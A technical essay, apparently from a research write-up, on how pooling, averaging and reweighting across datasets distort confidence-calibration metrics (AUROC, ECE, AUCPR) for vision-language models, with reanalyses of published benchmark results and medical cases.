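$$\frac12 + \frac{a-b}{2(a+b)(2-a-b)},$$

which is 0.5 when the accuracies are equal and rises as they move apart.

Pooling can also hide good ranking within each dataset. Suppose that in the easy dataset correct answers score 0.4 and incorrect ones 0.3, while in the hard dataset correct answers score 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.8. Each dataset has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.34. Pooled ECE never exceeds the sample-weighted mean of the separate ECEs, but pooled AUROC can be higher or lower than all the separate AUROCs.

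Pooling also weights the datasets more unevenly for AUROC than for ECE. Dataset $d$ contributes $n_d^2\,a_d(1-a_d)$ pairs, where $a_d$ is the model's accuracy, so doubling a dataset's size quadruples its number of pairs.

### Where BICR's lead comes from

Khanmohammadi and colleagues publish everything this calculation needs except the two terms themselves. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the counts and AUROCs are:

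| Dataset | Correct | Incorrect | Pairs (millions) | BICR, AUROC (%) | P(I Know), AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 8,670 | 3,898 | 33.80 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| POPE | 7,979 | 1,021 | 8.15 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 2,378 | 2,171 | 5.16 | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 810 | 910 | 0.74 | 66.3 | 65.8 |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 641 | 1,084 | 0.69 | 66.5 | 65.8 |
| MME-Finance | 461 | 431 | 0.20 | 70.1 | 71.0 |
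| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 28 | 32 | 0.001 | 77.9 | 70.9 |
| Total | 20,967 | 9,547 | 48.74 | | |

The full set of pairs numbers 20,967 × 9,547, or 200.17 million, so $\lambda$ = 48.74/200.17 = 0.2435. Weighting each AUROC by its number of pairs gives 77.24% for BICR and 77.20% for P(I Know). The published pooled figures are 80.14% and 77.19%. Solving for the between-dataset term gives

$$\frac{80.14 - 0.2435 \times 77.24}{0.7565} = 81.1\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{77.19 - 0.2435 \times 77.20}{0.7565} = 77.2\%.$$

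BICR's pooled lead is 2.95 points, and pairs from different datasets supply 2.94 of them. Within datasets, the two methods rank answers equally well.

The counts cover all 30,514 test questions, while the AUROCs cover the 30,241 for which every method returned a score. Scaling the counts down to match raises $\lambda$ to 0.246 and changes BICR's between-dataset figure to 81.0%. This scaling changes no figure in the next table by more than about 0.2 points. Averaging over five training runs is not a problem either, because $\lambda$ is the same in every run.

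This table shows the same calculation for the other methods, except CCPS. The last row uses only the model's accuracy on the dataset as the score, as in the two-dataset example.

| Method | Within (%) | Between (%) | Pooled (%) | Unweighted average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BICR | 77.2 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| InternalInspector | 75.6 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 70.2 |
| P(I Know) | 77.2 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 71.7 |
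| SAPLMA | 77.2 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| Self-Probing | 58.1 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| P(True) | 60.3 | 52.8 | 54.6 | 65.7 |
| Prompt Ensembles | 56.4 | 51.8 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| Dataset accuracy only | 50.0 | 76.5 | 70.1 | 50.0 |

BICR, P(I Know) and SAPLMA rank answers equally well within datasets, but their pooled AUROCs differ by up to six points. InternalInspector scores 2.4 points higher than P(I Know) when the questions are pooled, but 1.5 points lower when the datasets are weighted equally. The score that only identifies the dataset has a higher pooled AUROC than any of the three methods that need no training. This score has an unfair advantage because it uses the datasets' true accuracies, but any other values that put the datasets in the same order would give the same AUROC.

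The within-dataset column differs from the unweighted average because it depends mostly on GQA, which has 41% of the questions but 69% of the within-dataset pairs. MME-Finance has 2.9% of the questions and 0.4% of those pairs. If a method ranked answers about financial charts no better than chance, its pooled AUROC would barely change.

The result for Qwen3-VL-8B is typical. The next table shows BICR's lead over P(I Know) for all five models, in percentage points, with some counts reconstructed from rounded accuracies:

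| Model | $\lambda$ | Within | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.24 | 0.0 | +3.9 | +2.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.22 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +1.62 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.25 | +0.3 | +3.4 | +2.61 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.26 | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.48 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.24 | +0.4 | +3.3 | +2.62 |

For every model, between-dataset pairs account for at least 96% of the pooled lead. This explains why BICR has a higher average pooled AUROC than P(I Know) over the five models but falls slightly behind when datasets count equally.

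Between-dataset AUROC also depends on how a method ranks individual answers, so a high value doesn't prove that the method recognises datasets. But the results at a confidence threshold of 0.5 suggest that BICR does. With Qwen3-VL-8B, they imply that BICR gives a score above 0.5 to about 89% of the answers on POPE and 42% on ten-option MMMU-Pro, where the model does worse. For P(I Know), the shares are about 96% and 92%.

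The same fall in confidence gives BICR its low ECE on the hard datasets, so its leads in pooled AUROC and unweighted ECE probably reflect the same strength. Khanmohammadi and colleagues present BICR as the only method with the best average on both calibration and discrimination, but compared with P(I Know), these are largely the same advantage.

### P(True) and the artefact explanation

P(True), which has the model evaluate whether its own answer is correct, shows the opposite pattern. With Qwen3-VL-8B, its pooled AUROC is 54.6%, barely better than guessing, but its unweighted average is 65.7%. It has the highest AUROC of the eight methods on MME-Finance (79.6%) and on both versions of MMMU-Pro.

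Neither saturated confidence scores nor small datasets can produce these high AUROC values, although Khanmohammadi and colleagues attribute them to the combination. They call the values an artefact because, they argue, methods that need no training give nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, and such scores happen to produce a high AUROC on small datasets. If they were right, the unweighted average would overstate how well P(True) ranks answers.

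Saturation in the strict sense means ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5. If a share $t$ of the pairs are tied, AUROC can be at most $1 - t/2$, even if every other pair is ranked correctly, so an AUROC of 79.6% means that at most 41% of the pairs are tied. Crowding without ties, say between 0.990 and 0.999, does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so crowded scores can still carry information even if they are hard to use.

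Results from the other methods confirm that saturation doesn't by itself produce a high AUROC. Prompt Ensembles also gives high confidence throughout MMMU-Pro, but its AUROC there is about 42%, below chance. P(True) can reach a high AUROC without saturation. With LLaVA-NeXT-13B on ten-option MMMU-Pro, its AUROC is 68.0%, even though its results imply that about two thirds of its scores are below 0.5.

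The datasets are not small enough for luck either. For a score unrelated to correctness, AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}.$$

With the 461 correct and 431 incorrect answers in MME-Finance, the standard deviation of the AUROC under chance is 1.9 points, so P(True)'s 79.6% is about 15 standard deviations above chance. On the two versions of MMMU-Pro, P(True) is about 13 standard deviations above chance. The pattern also holds across models, as the lowest of P(True)'s 15 AUROCs on these three datasets with five models is 68.0%. An artefact is plausible only for LLaVA-in-the-Wild, which has 60 questions and isn't in the unweighted average.

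A better explanation is that P(True) ranks answers fairly well within some datasets, but its scores mean different things on different datasets. About 53% of the correct answers on POPE score below 0.5, and about 97% of the incorrect answers on GMAI-MMBench, a medical benchmark, score above 0.5. So if we compare a random correct answer from POPE with a random incorrect answer from GMAI-MMBench, P(True) gives the incorrect answer the higher score at least half of the time.

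Pairs like these strongly affect the pooled figure, because correct answers from POPE paired with incorrect answers from other datasets make up 45% of all between-dataset pairs. A method that gives half of the correct POPE answers a low score can't rank these pairs well.

The explanation accounts for only half of the gap between P(True)'s two summaries. Moving from the unweighted average to the pair-weighted one lowers its AUROC from 65.7% to 60.3%, because the weight rises from a sixth to 69% for GQA, where P(True)'s AUROC is only 60.9%. Adding the between-dataset pairs lowers it further, to 54.6%. P(True) ranks answers well within the financial and college-level datasets, but only slightly better than chance within POPE, where its AUROC is 55.4%.

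A passage on POPE in the same paper confuses the accuracy of the models' answers with the accuracy of P(True) at classifying those answers as right or wrong. It attributes P(True)'s ECE of nearly 50% to almost every answer falling in one high-confidence bin while accuracy is around 0.5. That figure is P(True)'s classification accuracy when a score above 0.5 counts as "correct". The five models answer between 84% and 89% of POPE's questions correctly, so with Qwen3-VL-8B, a confidence near 1 on every answer would give an ECE of about 11%.

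It is less clear why P(True) does best on some hard datasets. It may benefit from using the model's finished answer, which can show that a reply breaks off or never names an option. BICR and P(I Know) use the model's state before it has written anything. SAPLMA does use the answer, but its only training examples of wrong answers were short replies from GQA. Comparing P(True) on complete and incomplete replies would test this.

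P(True) is still not a good confidence score. Its ECE on ten-option MMMU-Pro is 60.4%, and on GMAI-MMBench it ranks answers less well than the three best probes. But its unweighted AUROC reflects a real ability to rank answers within a dataset, which is hard to see in the pooled figure.

### Why AUCPR falls with accuracy

AUCPR has a further complication, because it depends on accuracy as well as on ranking. At some confidence threshold, let $u$ be the share of correct answers above it and $v$ the share of incorrect answers above it. AUROC depends only on how $u$ and $v$ change together as the threshold moves. Precision also depends on the accuracy $a$:

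$$\text{precision} = \frac{a\,u}{a\,u + (1-a)\,v}.$$

If accuracy falls while $u$ and $v$ stay the same, fewer correct answers and more incorrect ones score above the threshold. Precision then falls at every threshold that has any incorrect answers above it, so AUCPR falls too.

Suppose a method gives a high score to 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones, and a low score to the rest. It ranks answers equally well at any accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its AUCPR depends on accuracy. At 90% accuracy, precision among the high scores is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.03) = 0.96, and AUCPR is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.95. At 30% accuracy, precision is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.21) = 0.53, and AUCPR is 0.8 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.49.

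With Qwen3-VL-8B, BICR's AUROC is nearly the same on the four-option and ten-option versions of MMMU-Pro (66.3% and 66.5%), but its AUCPR falls from 65.5% to 57.5% as the model's accuracy falls from 47.1% to 37.2%. Differences in accuracy can even reverse a comparison between datasets. P(True) ranks answers much better on ten-option MMMU-Pro than on POPE, yet its AUCPR is 46.3% on MMMU-Pro and 93.0% on POPE.

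This doesn't distort comparisons between methods on one dataset, where accuracy is the same for all of them, but it makes the summaries hard to interpret. BICR's pooled AUCPR with Qwen3-VL-8B is 90.3%, and its unweighted average is 74.8%. Much of that drop comes from the chance level, which falls from 68.7% for the pooled questions to an average of 57.7% for the six datasets. Someone comparing the two figures could easily conclude that BICR ranks answers much worse on the smaller datasets than it does. AUROC is safer for comparing datasets because its chance level is always 0.5.

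### The AUC paradox in mammography

The same problem occurs in medical research. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to detect breast cancer in X-rays from one American and one British source. Its AUC, another name for AUROC, was higher on the combined test set than on the X-rays from either source alone. They named this the AUC paradox and described it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups changes or disappears when the groups are combined.

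| Test set | Exams | Cancers | AUC, original model | AUC, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 11,593 | 102 | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| UK | 1,880 | 590 | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| Combined | 13,473 | 692 | 0.945 | 0.920 |

Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US exams and 31.4% of the UK exams, because the UK collection contained extra cancer cases. The model had learned to give UK images higher scores whether or not they showed cancer. A separate network could classify the images by source with an AUC of 0.954.

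The published counts give a $\lambda$ of 0.22, which means that only 22% of the pairs in the combined AUC compare patients from the same country. The AUC from these counts is 0.86 within countries and 0.97 between them. In 98% of the between-country pairs, the patient with cancer is British. A score based only on the patient's country would have a combined AUC of 0.88, higher than the model's AUC on American patients.

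Tsue and colleagues then retrained the model, sampling cancers and healthy exams equally from both countries so that the country no longer predicted the diagnosis. The AUC rose in each country but fell on the combined set. Anyone choosing between the models by pooled AUC would have picked the original, which was worse for patients in both countries.

A second case appeared in the US data, where screening exams and diagnostic exams had AUCs of 0.861 and 0.862 but a combined AUC of 0.903. Pooling didn't have this effect in the UK data, where the combined AUC for the two exam types was 0.915, below the 0.918 for screening alone. The paradox requires both a difference in cancer rates between the groups and a model whose scores follow that difference.

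### A probe that detected hard problems

In studies of text-only reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, the groups are individual problems. Several researchers have reported that probes trained on a model's hidden states early in its reasoning predict whether the final answer will be right. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, asked whether these probes detect how an attempt is going or only how hard the problem is.

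Separating the two requires many attempts at the same problem. Bulut used a public collection in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on 1,024 attempts, eight per problem, close to an earlier published result of 0.84. Bulut then evaluated the same probe within problems, using all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. The AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527.

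The probe detected which problems were hard, but within a problem it predicted which attempts would fail no better than chance. This held at all ten points that Bulut checked, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning. The two figures come from different sets of attempts, but the 22 problems account for 94% of the failures in the collection, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap.

A second analysis measured how well problem difficulty alone separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It covered 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, to 91,573 problems. Each answer's score was the success rate of the other answers to the same problem, and for 92% of the problems there was only one other answer. This crude score used neither the question nor the reasoning, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported for probes. For the 1,024 answers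 in the first analysis, where each score was based on 255 other answers, the AUROC was 0.981.

Bulut leaves open the possibility that hidden states contain some information about an attempt. Probes fitted to each problem separately found a clear signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. A probe trained with each problem's average removed reached at most 0.556. These checks came after the planned analyses. The probe studies also covered only mathematics, so the result may not carry over to other tasks.

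The study gives the same decomposition as above, with problems in place of datasets. If each problem has only one attempt, no two answers come from the same problem, so $\lambda$ is zero and pooled AUROC measures only between-problem ranking. The remedy is to check whether a method improves on a baseline that uses the question but not the attempt. In Bulut's test, adding early signals to such a baseline changed the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, with an interval for the change of −0.05 to +0.17.

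VLCB has one answer per question, so the special case applies. Its within-dataset AUROCs therefore also compare answers to different questions, and some of that ranking may come from recognising easier types of question. GQA's test questions fall into 91 detailed types, and GMAI-MMBench covers more than 40 clinical tasks. Splitting the datasets by type would move some pairs from the within group to the between group, and could well lower the 77.2% that three of the probes share.

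### Is ranking between datasets a skill?

In weather forecasting, Hamill and Juras's *Measuring forecast skill* (2006) showed that pooling forecasts from places with different climates can produce apparent skill where none exists. In one example, the forecasts for two places were random draws from each place's climate, so they contained no information about any particular day. The pooled measures still showed positive skill, which increased as the two climates moved apart, because the forecasts reflected the difference between the climates.

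Van Klaveren and colleagues drew a similar distinction for models that predict a patient's risk. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* (2014), they considered pairs of patients from the same hospital separately from pairs treated at different hospitals. They argued that the figure for same-hospital pairs matters most when the model supports decisions within a hospital, such as whom to treat first. A doctor making such a decision doesn't have to choose between a patient at their own hospital and one at another.

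On this view, BICR's pooled lead over P(I Know) is of little use to a hospital that uses a VLM only for medical images. On GMAI-MMBench with Qwen3-VL-8B, P(I Know) ranks answers better than BICR, with an AUROC of 68.4% against 64.7%. The between-dataset term also depends on which datasets the benchmark includes. Removing POPE would lower the pooled AUROC of the score based only on dataset accuracy from 70.1% to 61.5%, even though the remaining answers would be unchanged.

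However, many systems do receive mixed questions. Suppose the two datasets in the first example arrive as one stream of 2,000 questions, and the operator can have people check only 1,000 answers. Checking a random half would catch about 400 of the 800 errors. Checking the answers with the lowest scores would catch 700, even though the scores cannot rank answers within either dataset. For this operator, the pooled AUROC of 0.81 describes a real benefit.

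A weather forecaster knows which place a forecast is for and can easily look up its long-run rainfall, but a VLM's confidence method is not given the name of the dataset or the model's accuracy on it. The method has to infer from the image and the question whether the model is likely to fail, and a probe trained only on GQA has to do this for kinds of question absent from its training data. BICR's between-dataset AUROC is 81.1%, higher than the 76.5% available from dataset accuracy alone, so it does more than put the datasets in order.

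Recognising a hard dataset is not fundamentally different from recognising a hard question. VLCB's models always give the same answer to the same question, so every successful ranking is a ranking of questions by difficulty, and datasets are just one convenient way to group those questions.

Ranking answers between datasets is a real skill, but it is easy to replace when the user knows what kind of question is coming. With a few hundred marked answers of each kind, the user could estimate the model's accuracy on each and adjust the scores to match. Any adjustment that keeps the order of scores within a dataset leaves that dataset's AUROC unchanged, while the between-dataset AUROC can rise. P(I Know) might close most of the gap to BICR this way. Testing this would need only the existing scores, with the adjustment fitted on half of each dataset and evaluated on the other half.

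## Choosing a summary for the use at hand

A summary is most useful to someone whose questions resemble the mixture behind it. The main choices suit different questions:

| Summary | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Pooled | How good is the confidence on questions mixed like this test set? |
| Unweighted average | How good is it on a typical dataset in this collection? |
| Worst dataset | What is the least a user can count on, if all their questions resemble one of these datasets? |

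The same results can lead to very different conclusions depending on how they are summarized. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained VLMs to state one confidence in what they see and another in their reasoning, and combined the two into a single score. RLCR, the strongest rival in their tests, trains a model to state one overall confidence. With Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration has an average ECE of 0.098 over 13 benchmarks, against 0.167 for RLCR. Both methods do worst on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, where VL-Calibration has an ECE of 0.335 and RLCR 0.340. For this model, VL-Calibration clearly improves calibration on a typical dataset but hardly helps someone who only asks college-level questions. With the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, it helps on MMMU-Pro too, with an ECE of 0.220 against 0.357 for RLCR.

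### Reweighting to a user's own mix

Someone who knows roughly what they will ask can choose weights to match. Let $w_d$ be the share of their questions that resemble dataset $d$, with the shares adding up to 1. Because the Brier score is a plain mean over answers, the score for this mix is

$$\mathrm{Brier}(w) = \sum_d w_d\,\mathrm{Brier}_d .$$

Setting $w_d = n_d/N$ gives the pooled score, and $w_d = 1/D$ gives the unweighted average. The formula needs only the per-dataset scores, but it assumes, for example, that the user's medical questions are like those in the medical dataset. Weighting also can't make up for a small dataset. If a bank mostly asks about financial charts, its score would depend mostly on VLCB's 892 financial questions, however many questions the other datasets have.

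ECE and AUROC don't reweight this way. Suppose a model is right on 90% of an easy dataset and 50% of a hard one. A confidence method gives every easy answer 0.75 and every hard answer 0.72, so all the scores fall in the same bin. In the table, "averaged" means the weighted mean of the two datasets' results, and "recomputed" means the metric calculated on the mixed questions:

| Share of easy questions | Brier, either way | ECE, averaged | ECE, recomputed | AUROC, averaged | AUROC, recomputed |
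|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.261 | 0.206 | 0.146 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.205 | 0.185 | 0.035 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.150 | 0.164 | 0.076 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

The averaged ECE is too high because it ignores cancellation between overconfidence and underconfidence. Its trend is also wrong, since it falls steadily as easy questions become more common, while the recomputed ECE falls and then rises. The averaged AUROC stays at 0.50 because it leaves out every pair of one easy and one hard answer.

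The correct procedure gives each question in dataset $d$ the weight $w_d/n_d$ and then computes the metric. For ECE, the bin totals $G_{dk}$ from the section on pooling are enough:

$$\mathrm{ECE}(w) = \sum_k \Bigl|\sum_d \frac{w_d}{n_d}\,G_{dk}\Bigr| .$$

AUROC requires comparisons between datasets. Let $A_{de}$ be the probability that a random correct answer from dataset $d$ has higher confidence than a random incorrect answer from dataset $e$, with ties counting half. If $a_d$ is the model's accuracy on dataset $d$, then

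$$\mathrm{AUROC}(w) = \frac{\sum_d\sum_e w_d\,a_d\,w_e(1-a_e)\,A_{de}}{\bigl(\sum_d w_d\,a_d\bigr)\bigl(\sum_e w_e(1-a_e)\bigr)} .$$

Seven datasets give 49 values of $A_{de}$ for each model and method. Papers usually publish only the seven in which both answers come from the same dataset.

### What recent studies report

Two papers can both weight datasets equally and still publish different averages for the same results if they average over different datasets. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the same ECEs for VL-Calibration as Xiao and colleagues on ten benchmarks but omit three others that Xiao and colleagues include, on which VL-Calibration has a low ECE. The omission raises the average from 0.098 to 0.116 for the 4B model and from 0.071 to 0.081 for the 8B model. One of the omitted benchmarks is a subset of MathVerse, so the longer list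 effectively counts MathVerse twice.

Per-dataset results also let readers catch mistakes. The text of *VL-Calibration* gives the untrained 8B model's average ECE as 0.204, but the 13 results in its table average 0.401. The paper also discusses a reliability diagram pooled across all the benchmarks alongside the averaged ECEs. Overconfidence on some benchmarks can cancel underconfidence on others, so a pooled diagram can show better calibration than the average ECE does.

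Xuan and colleagues report accuracy and ECE separately for their five main benchmarks, without an overall average. But their results on IsoBench, which presents the same problems as images and as text, include an "All" column. With images, o3's ECE is 0.088 in mathematics, 0.162 in games, 0.094 in science and 0.034 in algorithms, but only 0.037 overall. An average weighted by number of questions could be that low only if algorithms supplied more than 90% of them, and the published accuracies rule this out. Xuan and colleagues almost certainly calculated the overall ECE from the pooled answers, so overconfidence in some subjects offsets underconfidence in others and hides most of o3's error on games.

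Some studies focus on how well confidence scores rank answers. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, report ranking measures for each of four datasets and leave ECE to a supplement. They argue that a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low needs a good ranking, and that many scores that rank well aren't probabilities. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step made scores based on token probabilities worse at ranking answers, even where accuracy improved.

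One of their measures, AUGRC, nevertheless improved on the two reasoning-heavy datasets. AUGRC is the share of answers that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over all confidence thresholds, so it improves when a model makes fewer mistakes, even if the ranking of answers by confidence gets worse. An average of AUGRC across datasets would therefore reflect their difficulty as well as the quality of the confidence scores.

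Two other studies combine results differently. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) pools three medical datasets for its main results and gives the separate results in an appendix. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) averages over models but keeps the test sets separate.

| Study | Datasets | Main summary | Separate results by dataset |
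|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | Five, plus IsoBench | None; IsoBench's domains appear to be pooled | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues | 13 | Unweighted average | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Ten of the same 13 | Unweighted average | Yes |
| Welch and colleagues | Four | Separate results | Yes |
| Byun and colleagues | Three | Pooled | In an appendix |
| Tu and colleagues | Several image-classification sets | Average over models | Yes |

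The safest comparisons are between methods in the same table, on the same dataset and with the same model. A shared dataset name doesn't guarantee that results from two papers are comparable. On MathVista, Xuan and colleagues report 50.0% accuracy for o3, while Xiao and colleagues report 67.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. The two studies must differ in which questions they use or how they mark answers, and either difference would change ECE.

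The choice of questions also matters on Visual SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, because Xuan and colleagues compute ECE only over the questions a model attempts. Most of these studies compute ECE with ten bins of equal width, but Tu and colleagues use 15 bins with equal numbers of answers.

Comparisons between tables in the same paper can be unsafe too. Yang and colleagues give the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B an average ECE of 0.402 in one table and 0.275 in another, both over ten benchmarks. AUROC also differs, at 0.561 and 0.664, so the confidence scores in the two tables were probably obtained differently.

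A low ECE on every dataset doesn't show that a model's confidence depends on how well it reasoned about a particular question. Yang and colleagues tested this by hiding a model's reasoning from it before it stated its confidence. The average confidence of models trained with VL-Calibration rose slightly, by 0.012 for the 4B model and 0.018 for the 8B model. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty. But if the 4B model had learned only one success rate per benchmark, its AUROC within each would be 0.50, and its average is 0.764. It must be distinguishing between questions in the same benchmark, perhaps from the question and image alone.

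### One threshold, several error rates

Many users want to accept answers above some confidence threshold and have a person check the rest. If the scores are calibrated on a dataset, at most 20% of the answers there with confidence of at least 0.8 are wrong, because their average confidence is at least 0.8. Calibration on pooled data guarantees this only for the pool as a whole.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested thresholds on three sets of medical questions, using the same five VLMs as VLCB. SLAKE covers radiology, PATH-VQA covers pathology, and GMAI-MMBench, which VLCB also uses, covers many specialties. The table shows what happens when InternVL3.5-14B's answers need a BICR score of at least 0.8. The last row is a calculation for a user whose questions come equally from all three:

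| Dataset | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Answers accepted (%) | Errors among accepted answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 72.3 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 60.9 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| PATH-VQA | 43.5 | 4.2 | 34.6 |
| Equal mix | 58.9 | 13.1 | 19.7 |

The threshold seems to keep errors below 20% on the mix, but more than a third of the accepted pathology answers are wrong. GMAI-MMBench dominates the combined error rate because it supplies most of the accepted answers. If $\kappa_d$ is the share of answers accepted on dataset $d$ and $r_d$ is the error rate among them, the error rate for any mix is

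$$r(w) = \frac{\sum_d w_d\,\kappa_d\,r_d}{\sum_d w_d\,\kappa_d}.$$

Averaging the error rates without the $\kappa_d$ would be wrong, but publishing both the error rates and the $\kappa_d$ for a few thresholds lets any user calculate their own rate.

Across BICR and InternalInspector, at least some answers passed the 0.8 threshold for 28 combinations of method, model and dataset. The error rate among those answers exceeded 20% in 12 of the combinations and reached 72.3% in the worst, LLaVA-NeXT-13B with BICR on pathology. Without labelled local questions, a hospital could not tell whether its own error rate was above 20%.

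### How many medical answers could skip review

Khanmohammadi and colleagues mainly studied how many answers a hospital could accept without review if it had some labelled questions of its own. They tested nine confidence methods: all of VLCB's except P(I Know), plus two simple scores based on token probabilities. As in VLCB, the probes were trained only on data from GQA. The researchers used half of each dataset as the hospital's labelled questions and the other half as the test set.

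For each of 100 candidate thresholds, the procedure calculated an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted answers. It then chose the threshold that accepted the most answers while keeping this limit at or below 20%. The limits are strict enough that, even with 100 candidates, the chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is above 20% is at most 5%. This guarantee holds only if future questions are like the labelled ones. If no threshold qualifies, the hospital can't accept any answers.

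They also tried spending half of the labelled questions on training a new probe and the other half on choosing its threshold. These are the shares of test answers that could skip review, with the five models' answers combined:

| Dataset | Models' mean accuracy (%) | Best method without medical training (%) | BICR trained on medical questions (%) | Labelled questions for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
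| SLAKE | 60.9 | 11.5 | 37.6 | 1,000 |
| GMAI-MMBench | 47.2 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 2,500 |
| PATH-VQA | 39.5 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 2,500 |

No single figure for "medicine" would help both a radiology department and a pathology department. The last three shares average 19.4%, which is about half of what is possible on SLAKE and well above what is possible on the other two.

Combining the models also hides large differences between them. On SLAKE, the best method without medical training could hand off 54.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, 50.7% of Gemma-3-27B's and 47.8% of InternVL3.5-14B's, but only 5.0% of DeepSeek-VL2's and none of LLaVA-NeXT-13B's. A hospital would normally use one model, so the combined figure of 11.5% does not describe a situation it is likely to face.

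ECE and AUROC predicted these shares poorly. On SLAKE, InternalInspector had the lowest ECE, 3.1%, but could hand off only 7.6% of answers, fewer than the simple token-based scores could. On GMAI-MMBench, BICR and one of the token-based scores had almost identical AUROCs, 0.627 and 0.625, but BICR could hand off 2.1% of answers and the token-based score 7.1%. With a threshold this strict, the share depends on the answers with the highest confidence, while both metrics average over all answers.

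The statistical safety margin is worth using, although it requires many labels. When the researchers chose the most permissive threshold with at most 20% errors on the labelled questions, without a margin, the error rate on the test questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With the margin, it did so in one of 210. However, with 250 or fewer labels, no threshold qualified for the five models combined on any dataset.

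For one strong model, it can be better to use all the labels to set the threshold. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, the original BICR probe could hand off 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, compared with 5.1% when half of the labels were used to train a new probe.

These results apply to new questions about familiar images. SLAKE has nearly 12 questions per image, and every test image also appears among the labelled questions. When the researchers adjusted the calculation to cover new images, the 11.5% on SLAKE fell to zero and the 37.6% fell to 30.6%. GPT-5 mini marked the answers, and no clinician checked its marking. A 20% error rate would be far too high for many medical uses. At a 5% error rate, no method could hand off any answers, even for a single model.

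### One correction for all datasets, or one each

Recalibration uses labelled answers to learn a function that converts raw scores into better probabilities. A common version, Platt scaling, fits a logistic curve. In one form it is

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\alpha$ stretches or compresses the scores and $\beta$ shifts them. Temperature scaling is the special case $\alpha = 1/T$ and $\beta = 0$. For a single confidence score, a temperature can never move a value from above 0.5 to below it. It therefore can't fix a method that gives 0.9 to every answer on a dataset where only 37% are right.

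A shared correction works well when a method makes similar errors everywhere. Tu and colleagues found this with 35 image–text models such as CLIP, which match an image to a list of labels rather than writing answers. A temperature fitted on one dataset lowered ECE on others, even when the labels were different, and fitting it on 40 to 50 images worked nearly as well as using the full set. A temperature is more flexible for these classifiers because it changes the scores of all the labels and can bring the highest one below 0.5. The result may not carry over to VLMs that generate text.

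Byun and colleagues applied Platt scaling to models that generate text, using radiology questions from VQA-RAD, VQA-Med-2019 and the English part of SLAKE. All eight models they tested, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, were overconfident. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling lowered the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as yes/no questions, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. ECE after scaling was higher, about 0.10 for both types of question, when calculated with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

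AUROC did not change, because Platt scaling with a positive $\alpha$ keeps the answers in the same order. This AUROC was computed on pooled data, so the three datasets evidently shared one correction per question type. The low ECE is therefore good evidence of calibration on this mixture, but errors on the separate datasets may partly cancel when pooled.

Improving how confidence scores rank answers within a dataset requires new information. When Byun and colleagues added a measure of whether the model had relied on the image, AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average.

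Correcting each dataset separately can remove errors that a shared correction can't. In the earlier example, the model gives a constant confidence of 0.7 on two equally large datasets, where its accuracies are 90% and 50%. Separate corrections can change the scores to 0.9 and 0.5, which reduces ECE on each dataset from 0.2 to zero.

Correcting each dataset separately also raises pooled AUROC from 0.50 to 0.74, because it ranks answers from easier datasets above those from harder ones. AUROC within each dataset is still 0.50. If each correction gives the exact accuracy at every score, pooled AUROC can't fall, since no other ranking based on the score and the dataset could be better, but it can fall if the corrections are fitted on few labels. A higher pooled AUROC after recalibration may therefore reflect only information about which dataset each question came from.

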